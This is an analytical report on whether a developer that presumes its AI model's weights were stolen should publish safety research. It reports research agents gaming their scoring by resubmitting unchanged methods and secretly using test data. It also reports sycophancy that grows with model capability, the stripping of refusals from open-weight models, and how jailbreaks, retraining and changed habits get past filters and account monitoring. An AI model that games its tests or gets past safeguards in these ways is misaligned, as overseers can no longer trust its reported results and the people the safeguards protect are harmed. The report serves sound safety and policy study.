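More capable models were better at knowing what is right but more prone to flatter users. RLHF could encourage flattery, since people like to hear that they are right, but it is probably not the main cause, because the flattery trend was almost as strong, at −65.6%, in models that had not yet been through chat training.

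If the correlation is high, publishing a method for raising the score prevents little harm, because the rival's score will improve anyway when it trains a bigger model. A published fix is worth more when the correlation is low or negative, since the fault will not go away as the rival's models improve. On this evidence, methods for reducing sycophancy are better candidates for sharing than methods for raising TruthfulQA scores.

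The study compares different models, so it doesn't measure how much any particular safety method adds to a model's capabilities. To learn that, a developer would need to compare one model before and after somebody applies the method. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its record, follows accuracy almost perfectly across models (95.5%) but can still be a fair way to compare techniques on a single model. The most capable models in their published sample of scores, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are now old, so the individual figures may well have changed, though the study's approach would work just as well on current models.

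### Fixes found by automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a before-and-after test of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train away ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results on a leaderboard and continued for up to 48 hours.

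Each fault had three to five safety tests. A method's score on a test was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so a rise from 40% to 70% scored one half. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. They rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following precise instructions. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

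The abstract describes general capability as "largely" preserved, though the version on Anthropic's website, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the qualifier. Either way, the result counts against the idea that every alignment fix must make a model much more capable. But the rule excluded methods only for reducing capability, so a method that made the model better at mathematics would have passed. The tests would also miss commercial spillover. A model that makes fewer things up and ignores instructions hidden in documents is worth more to a business even if its mathematics score hasn't changed.

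The experiment also included models like those a rival might own. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week on GLM-4-32B, from the Chinese company Z.AI, and another 12 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The agents reduced the ten faults together on each model.

The agents themselves may do more to improve a rival's models' capabilities than the fixes they found. Chen and colleagues published their code, and someone could replace the safety tests with programming or chemistry tests and keep the rest of the system. They estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not including training the small models. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) described the work as an early look at AI systems that improve other AI systems. Anthropic had already released related tools. In *Automated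 Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published agents that look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its supervisor. This is a safety problem because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, but solving it is also a way to get more ability out of a model when good teachers are scarce. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released an agent that trains away safety failures with little human help.

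It is easy to exaggerate how much these methods would improve a rival's capabilities. A company that wants a better programming model already has people and agents searching for improvements, and they have probably found most of the easy ones, while far fewer people have worked on sycophancy. The evidence that agents outperform human researchers is also weaker than it looks. According to Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. But the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison. They also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score,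 and others secretly used the test data. A rival that borrowed the code without the monitoring might believe in improvements that were not real.

These tools are more useful to a rival that has stolen model weights. The agents ran on a leading commercial model, and anyone who has the weights of such a model can run the agents privately, without an account that the developer could close.

Theft also increases the safety benefit of sharing a method, especially if the thief took an unfinished model. In another part of the study, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and its alignment scores came close to those of the released model. Published training recipes for open-weight models use hundreds or thousands of times more data at this stage. Chen and colleagues warn that they measured only the ten faults, so the result does not show that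 the early version was as safe overall as the released model. Still, a thief with an unfinished model could use such a method to make it much less erratic and therefore much easier to use.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out how it reaches its answers. Safety researchers hope this will show whether a model is concealing something, but an engineer who understands why a model works may also see how to build a better one. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, concludes that there is no general answer, and that researchers should compare how far a piece of work would advance alignment with how far it would advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan were most concerned about basic discoveries, which can suggest new designs to anyone who reads them.

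The post grew out of a discussion about a new model design called H3. In 2022 Anthropic had described induction heads, parts of a model that notice when a sequence from earlier in the text is starting again and predict that it will continue as before. The inventors of H3 then credited this work with inspiring a test problem for their design. H3 was meant to handle long texts with less computing than the usual design, in which the computing needed for attention (the step where the model relates each word to the others) grows with the square of the text's length. A second design, Hyena, built on H3. According to a comment under a later case study, evidently written by Chan, the discussion started when safety researchers on Twitter took H3 for a capability advance that had come from interpretability.

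*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that the two designs would probably not shorten the time to powerful AI by much. Commenters in the same thread agreed that H3 was weak evidence either way. They suggested that almost all attempts to build extra structure into these networks eventually do worse than simply making the networks larger, with a few exceptions, most obviously attention.

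Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about how cautious to be. One saw no reason to single out interpretability. He thought researchers should withhold results they strongly suspect will advance capabilities, as some physicists did with nuclear research, but not because of a vague worry about the whole subject. Another replied, in effect, that the odds are bad from the start, because improving a model seems easier than understanding it and far more people are paid to improve models. This commenter preferred invitation-only workshops to open publication.

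Some researchers outside the safety debate hope that interpretability research will make models more capable, the effect that worries safety researchers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, defends the field partly by arguing that close study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", and urges researchers to look for methods that lead from analysis to better models. If this is correct, interpretability does make models more capable, but mostly through informal analysis by people who were already trying to improve their models, and a developer would not stop them by withholding its own methods.

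Interpretability methods are more useful to a thief than to an ordinary customer, because they require access to the model's internals, which a customer using it over the internet doesn't have. Publishing a technique for detecting deception inside a model therefore helps a thief check the stolen copy. A discovery about why the standard model design works mostly helps people who are designing new models.

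### Withholding by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, went much further in November 2018, when it said in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that it would keep most of its results private unless somebody made a case for releasing them.

MIRI illustrated the danger with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with an upper and a lower limit, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but never faster, and if alignment research produced only ideas like this, MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI thought a successful theory of alignment might turn out like probability theory, and that nobody could tell in advance,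 so it wanted to wait, perhaps for a long time, before releasing anything.

Spillover was only part of MIRI's reason for keeping research private. MIRI also thought that its half-formed ideas were of little use to others, and that explaining them took time away from research. Its researchers reported thinking more freely in closed sessions because they didn't have to worry in advance about where an idea might lead. MIRI expected the policy to bring fewer recruits, less outside criticism, less help to other researchers and more difficulty raising money. It also noted that releasing a result later would give others less time to build on it and make them more likely to duplicate the work.

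MIRI kept recruiting. In *2018 in review* (2019), it reported three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Its leaders later felt that their alignment research had failed, and the institute turned towards policy and public warnings. This is weak evidence about secrecy, because the research might have failed without secrecy too, and outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished ideas would have advanced anyone's capabilities.

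MIRI's argument is strongest for basic theory, because nobody can foresee its uses and no particular model urgently needs it. The argument is weaker for a warning that a stolen model sometimes evades security settings, because the warning's effects are much easier to judge and delaying it does more harm. The argument still applies to new training methods that the developer itself does not yet understand well.

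### Comparing the kinds of finding

Nobody has measured spillover for each kind of finding, so the ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above. They assume that the rival has the weights and can retrain the model. Spillover from general methods is lower if the rival cannot train its own models.

| Kind of finding | Safety value to a holder of the weights | Capabilities spillover |
|---|---|---|
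| Warning about a rare fault in the stolen model | High: it describes the very model that the holder is running, and ordinary tests may miss the fault | Low: it contains no training recipe, though avoiding the fault makes the copy somewhat more useful |
| Training fix for a fault that grows or persists with scale, such as sycophancy | High: a bigger model will not cure it, and the fix may work on the copy as well as on later models | Low to medium: Chen and colleagues found general ability about level, but more dependable models are easier to sell |
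| General method for making models follow people's preferences | Medium: a commercial copy has already had such training, so the holder gains mainly in other models | High: RLHF shows that such methods can make existing abilities far more usable |
| Technique for inspecting a model's internals | Medium: the holder has the access it requires, but must still work out what to do about the results | Medium: most techniques lead nowhere commercially, but a basic discovery can suggest new designs |
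| Technique for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | Medium: it shows the holder what the copy could do in an accident | High: the holder can use the same technique to get more work from the copy |
| Agents that search for training fixes automatically | Medium to high: they can work on faults that nobody has published a fix for | High: the holder can aim them at other goals, and can run them privately on the stolen model |

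## Whether shared safety methods lead rivals to take larger risks

A safety method that does not make a model more capable can still lead a rival to take larger risks with it. This response to added safety, called risk compensation, may leave the total danger greater than before.

The idea that safety measures lead people to take larger risks comes from road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman linked seat belt laws to more aggressive driving, which cancelled part of the belts' protection. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on safety measures in groups of AI models, lists this finding alongside later ones, including a study that linked helmet rules in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. Nuclear locks raised a similar fear, that the Soviet Union would use them to keep its weapons on higher alert.

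Peltzman's finding is not an argument against seat belts, because the drivers' extra risk-taking offset only part of the benefit. Similarly, risk compensation is a reason not to publish a safety method only if the rival would take enough extra risk to outweigh the method's benefit.

### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a game in which sharing safety methods can lead rivals to take larger risks. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful new technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which the other can see. In every round, both states simultaneously decide whether to deploy the technology and in which version. A state at level 2 can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, which is most likely to win but which it understands least, or a weaker version that it understands better.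 It can also wait, since each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level at the end of each round. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

The game ends when one state wins or either causes a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1. Stafford and colleagues call e the enmity between the states and keep it between 0 and 1, so losing is bad but a shared disaster is worse. Waiting makes a state's own deployment safer but gives the rival time to win or cause a disaster first.

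In one example, e is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state at level 2 uses it. If the strongest version's chance is above about 20%, neither state uses it before mastering the technology. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it only if the state that is behind catches up. Below 17%, they use it at every stage. A safety method that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore move the states from their most cautious behaviour to their most reckless, and make a disaster at some point in the race more likely. Further cuts would reduce the total risk, because the states would already be using the strongest version and have no riskier version to switch to.

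The game often has several stable patterns of play, and Stafford and colleagues assumed that the states would settle on the safest. They found similar results when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, when no knowledge level was completely safe, and when more than two states raced.

### A worked example

A single decision with invented numbers shows the same effect. Suppose a rival can deploy either a safe version of an AI system, with a 40% chance of winning and a 1% risk of disaster, or a powerful version, with a 60% chance of winning and a 20% risk of disaster. A win is worth 1 to the rival, a disaster is worth -2, and any other outcome is worth 0.

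- Safe version: 0.40 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.38
- Powerful version: 0.60 × 1 − 0.20 × 2 = 0.20

The rival picks the safe version. Then a developer publishes a method that halves both risks.

- Safe version: 0.40 × 1 − 0.005 × 2 = 0.39
- Powerful version: 0.60 × 1 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.40

The powerful version is now slightly better for the rival, and the risk of disaster rises from 1% to 10%. That would make r, the share of the risk that a finding removes, negative in the formula for the benefit of publishing.

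Now suppose a win is worth 2. Before publication, the powerful version was worth 0.80 and the safe version 0.78, so the rival was already using the powerful one. The same method cuts the risk from 20% to 10%.

| Share of both risks that the method removes | Rival's choice and disaster risk if a win is worth 1 | Rival's choice and disaster risk if a win is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Safe, 1% | Powerful, 20% |
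| 40% | Safe, 0.6% | Powerful, 12% |
| 50% | Powerful, 10% | Powerful, 10% |
| 80% | Powerful, 4% | Powerful, 4% |
| 95% | Powerful, 1% | Powerful, 1% |

The cautious rival switches once a method removes a little over 47% of the risk. Beyond that point, the method makes the world safer than before only if it removes more than 95%. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it reduces the risk substantially. Judging each publication separately could also mislead a developer. Two methods that each remove 40% of the risk are harmless alone, but together they could remove 64%, which would make the rival switch and raise the risk to 7.2%.

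Stafford and colleagues also suggest making the weaker version safer, so that states choose it over the stronger one. Suppose a win is worth 1.8, and the risk of disaster is 5% with the weaker version and 20% with the stronger one. The rival prefers the stronger version, which has a value of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the weaker one. A method that cuts only the weaker version's risk, to 1%, raises its value to 0.70. The rival then switches to it, and the risk of disaster falls from 20% to 1%. For a stolen model, this would favour publishing ways to run it with narrow permissions over ways to make it dependable without supervision.

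### How often would the total risk rise?

In a related model by Trager, Dafoe, Stafford and two others, companies choose a level of performance, and higher performance is riskier. When a safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level, companies move to higher performance to beat their competitors, and their systems can end up as dangerous as before. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying competition over AI, made a web app for exploring the model.

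The companies stop increasing performance when they reach the highest level they can practically achieve, which the app's makers call the performance boundary. At that point, any safety improvement reduces the risk. A company that ignores safety is probably already at the boundary, but a small improvement might make more careful companies more reckless because they are further from it.

In this model a breakthrough can also leave the total risk higher than before, but only if it works at every level of performance and the competition picks its winner in a particular way. The modelers call this an edge case, "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Stafford and colleagues found such increases in risk more readily, partly because the states in their model choose among only a few versions, so a small change in safety can cause a large jump in risk. Real developers have more intermediate options,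 such as connecting an agent to one network before connecting it to ten. In both models rivals compensate by taking larger risks, but the models share several authors, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent results would be.

### Bitter enemies and thieves

Sharing safety methods helps more reliably between bitter enemies because they are more likely to be using the most dangerous version already. On Stafford and colleagues' scale, the rival in the worked example has an enmity of about 0.33 when a win is worth 1 and 0.5 when it is worth 2, if every failure to win counts as a loss. At 0.33 the rival is cautious enough that a published method could tempt it to take more risk, but at 0.5 it is already using the most dangerous version. Enmity is still bad for everyone, and raising it never lowers the total risk in their game, but it does make a safety method more likely to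 help.

A thief that already uses a stolen model on its most sensitive work is like the rival for whom a win is worth 2. Publishing a fix cannot tempt it into something it is already doing. But a partial fix might persuade a thief that keeps its copy on isolated machines, perhaps because it doesn't trust the model, to start using it on sensitive work. The theft is weak evidence of which kind of thief a rival is, because a thief willing to risk getting caught may not be willing to let an unreliable agent run an air-defence network.

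Theft can also change how much risk a rival takes by helping it catch up. In the game, a state that is behind may be more dangerous than one that has caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. When enmity is high and the technology gives the trailing state a fair chance of winning, that state deploys a system it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues also briefly consider a world in which spying leaves the great powers with no secrets. Bitter rivals at the same level would take fewer risks, but states once too weak to compete could join the race.

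The argument about spying assumes that a thief gains knowledge along with capability, since a state in the game can only deploy versions that its own knowledge allows. This doesn't hold for stolen weights, because the thief can run a model it could not have built, and so may be in more danger than any state in the game. Safety findings would supply some of the missing knowledge, which strengthens the case for helping a thief that is already using the model. But a thief that knows how little it understands may be holding back for that reason, and the findings might lead it to start using the model.

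A developer or its government could also ask for something in return. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) analyses a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact would be hard to reach with a rival that stole the weights, because the rival would have to admit the theft before promising not to use the copy, and it would already have much of what the leader could offer.

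### What people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

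The winner, or both players in a tie, could later suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People with a 90% maximum did not play more safely than people with a 60% maximum, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The result about falling behind came from later, exploratory analysis. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This effect was barely statistically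 significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates were in the opposite direction.

The opponent's last move mattered much more. In the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

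The comparison between the risk levels is more relevant to risk compensation. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time with either higher maximum. People took more chances when the danger was much smaller, but the 10% group was added later and had a different mix of nationalities. After the first round, the difference was not significant once the analysis controlled for such factors.

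Players lost little of the benefit by taking more risks. At those average rates, a winner's chance of a setback would be about 51% in the 90% group, 33% in the 60% group and 6% in the 10% group. Total risk could not have risen in the 10% group, because even a player who always chose Unsafe would have had only a 10% chance of a setback. Players in the 60% group would have been in more danger than those in the 90% group if they had chosen Unsafe more than about 85% of the time, but the two groups behaved almost identically.

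This is mild evidence against the fear that safer technology makes a race more dangerous overall. But nobody in the experiment received a safety method from a competitor, and the players knew the exact odds. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it. Players who lost the race never faced one, so Unsafe choices were less risky for anyone who expected to lose. People playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from a government that fears military defeat.

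Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time, compared with 56% for people and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In races with three to five players, the small OpenAI model GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when last than when leading (33% compared with 20%), but it chose Unsafe more often when leading if its instructions described a company executive with a large appetite for risk. Some models may not understand the game well enough for their choices to be informative. A small Qwen model in the study recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

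### Known risks, one prize and a calculating rival

Stafford and colleagues assume that both states know how likely each version is to cause a disaster, but a thief without the developer's notes might badly underestimate the danger. Suppose the cautious rival in the worked example believes that the powerful version has a 5% risk when the real figure is 20%. It values that version at 0.50 and deploys it. If the developer publishes a warning that reveals the real risk, the rival switches to the safe version and the risk falls from 20% to 1%. If the developer publishes the warning together with the method that halves both risks, the rival keeps using the powerful version and the risk falls only to 10%.

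Publishing a method can do the most harm when the method sounds more effective than it is. If a method reduces the powerful version's risk only from 20% to 15%, but a rival using the safe version believes the risk has fallen to 5%, the rival will switch and face a 15% risk. Developers should therefore state the limits of any method they share, as Chen and colleagues did when they warned that they had measured only ten faults.

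The game also has a single prize, which only one state can win. AI developers usually compete under different conditions, because several companies can sell good models at once and the reward for a slightly better one may be small. With less to win, rivals would be more cautious, but as in the worked example, cautious rivals are the ones that a safety method can lead to take larger risks. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In that model, giving each company more resources to divide between speed and safety always brought AGI sooner, but it could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. Publishing a method that saves a rival from doing its own safety research is a little like giving it more resources.

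Some military uses are better described as a winner-takes-all race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide them. In such races, states that discover they are close in capability may cut safety drastically to win. A theft brings a rival close to the developer and lets the rival learn exactly how capable the stolen model is. If a small lead would decide the race, the thief is therefore more likely to be using the copy at full power already, in which case a shared safety fix would help.

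Finally, the rival in the game works out which option is best and takes it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that this describes some AI developers well, such as one that cares about the risks but has a competitor close behind. A company under pressure from regulators, its staff or the public may instead adopt whatever measures satisfy them, whether or not those measures reduce the risk most for their cost.

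The participants in the race experiment did not closely follow the odds either. They reacted to their opponent's last move and behaved similarly whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Rivals that copy each other in this way would increase their risk-taking less in response to a safety method than the states in Stafford and colleagues' model do, so they would keep more of the method's benefit. A laboratory whose government has ordered it to put the stolen model into service by a fixed date would also keep more of the benefit, because it will meet that date with or without the published method, and the method makes an accident less likely.

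## What publishing misuse safeguards gives to someone who holds the weights

A thief has its own reasons to fix faults that cause accidents, but misuse safeguards mostly protect other people, and a thief that controls who uses its copy may see no need for them. Some thieves would still want them. A competitor selling a stolen model under another name doesn't want its customers to commit crimes with it, and a government holding a stolen model doesn't want terrorists to use it. A developer could help these thieves by publishing how its safeguards work, but people trying to get past the safeguards would read the description too.

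Developers protect a model in four layers. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter requests and answers, and watch customers' accounts. Outsiders can't examine a stolen model, but they can download an open-weight model and do whatever a thief could do with a stolen one. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the open-weight models researchers study are much smaller than the leading commercial ones and so cost less to retrain.

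### Removing dangerous material before training

It is hard to prompt a model into explaining a subject that was missing from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this remains true once someone else has the weights. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for a list of suspect terms, and a small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, decided which documents with at least two matches to drop. More than 90% of documents never needed the classifier, so the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document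 with at least two matches, about 8% of the main training set.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of fairly harmless questions about weapons-related biology. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then retrained the models as an attacker would, for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training, a method that usually fails within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the suppression in the other models.

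This layer therefore survives theft better than any other, but if a stolen model lacks it, a well-meaning thief would have to retrain the model from scratch to add it. Publishing the method therefore helps only with the rival's next model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that curating data takes a lot of computing power, large datasets and control of the training process, while filters around a finished model need none of these.

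A model trained on filtered data could still answer questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a passage containing the answer, and none of their defences withstood retraining combined with such passages. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for behaviours such as writing abusive text. It is probably also less effective against hacking than in virology, since much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering huge datasets is expensive and error-prone, and can lower data quality.

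O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable data and the skill to use it. The data may cost far more, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A government with its own biologists could easily afford both. A criminal group with no biologists could easily afford the computing but might be stopped by the lack of data.

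Later studies, all on small models, have made filtering more precise and harder to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. They also found that a model can still learn to refuse questions about the subject it is missing, which some researchers had doubted.

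In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by making a model worse at the unwanted subject. Once every 50 training steps, they adjusted it to predict some of the removed medical documents less well. Restoring their largest model, with about a billion weights, to the level of an unfiltered one took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest to twentyfold in the largest, so it may be larger still in commercial models. Maiwald and colleagues saw a similar trend in models trained on proteins, where the cost of recovering what filtering had removed rose with size but was still only about $80 for the largest.

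*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested confining the unwanted knowledge to particular weights, which the developer can then delete. In a small experiment on Wikipedia articles, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than data filtering did. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer could use such a method to make two versions of a model and offer the complete one only to trusted users. A developer that presumes theft must then consider which version the thief took, since the complete one still contains the dangerous knowledge.

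Publishing a filtering method does little to help an attacker, who can find the gaps in a model's knowledge by testing it. Publishing the removed text would help more, because it is a ready-made collection of the material an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but not the text they had filtered out, even though it was only a substitute for dangerous material.

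### Refusals

Open-weight models show how easily someone who holds the weights can remove refusals. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the usual name for such versions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites research that describes safety training as a wrapper around a model's abilities, which leaves those abilities in place.

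Publishing how a developer trains refusals gives almost nothing to a hostile holder of the weights. It may be more useful to people without the weights who are trying to trick the model on the developer's own service, since a detailed account could show them which kinds of request the training covered badly.

A well-meaning holder already has the model's refusals and mainly needs to avoid losing them by accident. Companies often retrain a model on their own documents, and this can weaken its safeguards, as happened in the Wikipedia test. A developer could publish a warning about this and a set of test questions to ask after any retraining. Attackers would already know everything in the warning, and it would also help the developer's own customers if they retrain the model.

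A holder may also remove refusals for legitimate reasons. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators used a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. A rival's security staff would face the same refusals with a stolen model and would be tempted to remove them for all users.

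### Filters on requests and answers

The filters stay on the developer's servers, so a holder who wants them has to build its own. Anthropic published the most detailed design in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that guard a model against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

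To build the filters, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusals wrote examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Other programs translated and reworded these examples and added known tricks for getting past safeguards. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller models to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. They published the rules, the steps and the formulas used in training, but said they had left out certain details "to preserve system security".

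Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. This version also refused too many harmless requests, so they built a more practical one and tested it with automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 4.4% of these attacks succeeded, down from 86% without the filters. Running the model took 23.7% more computing, and it refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic also said that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

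Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced most of that computing with a probe, a very small program that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while writing. The probe estimates the chance that an exchange is harmful as

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Because one odd word can produce a high score, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. They also made the training concentrate on the points where the probe was most confident of harm, since a conversation that ends badly often begins innocently. For a model with 27 billion weights, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

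The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, which sees both the request and the answer. The final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's, with the probe counting for 55%. In a month of trials on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimates the extra computing at about 1%.

The evidence that the new system is also harder to beat is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If the new system had been no better, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

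A rival with a stolen model has most of what it needs to copy this design, because the model can write the training examples and the rival can read its activations. The second system's lower use of computing power also matters, because a rival short of chips might not accept the first. If its chips could answer a million requests a day without filters, the first system would cut that to about 810,000 and the second to about 990,000. The rival would still have to train and test its own filters, and small errors matter. In Anthropic's own test, a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive some text after the filter had flagged it.

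The design works for any list of forbidden subjects, so a government could use it to block criticism of its leaders as easily as instructions for making nerve agents. Publishing an accurate filter that takes little compute to run therefore also helps censors.

### Watching accounts

The developer also can't monitor how people use a stolen copy of its model. CBS News reported that Anthropic had found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and had banned and reported their accounts. A competitor that sells access to a stolen model could set up its own monitoring, since it would have customers, payment records and logs. If the competitor releases the weights, nobody can monitor how they are used.

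Publishing a description of suspicious behaviour helps other companies detect attackers, but it also helps attackers avoid detection. This harms the developer more than publishing a filter design would, because attackers can easily change their habits. When American agencies listed the signs of distillation, such as accounts that are busy around the clock, the distillers could read the list too. A group that cut each account's working day from 24 hours to eight would still need three times as many accounts to copy as much, and every new account is another chance of getting caught. A developer can often get most of the benefit by sharing the list privately with other companies that sell access to models, but it can't safely share it with a company running a stolen copy of its model.

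### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published requirements for military ciphers, one of which became the rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Modern cryptographers publish their designs so that outsiders can search for weaknesses, and if someone steals a key, they replace it without redesigning the cipher. A developer that presumes its weights have been stolen already assumes that the enemy knows a great deal, so the rule might seem to be a reason to publish every safeguard.

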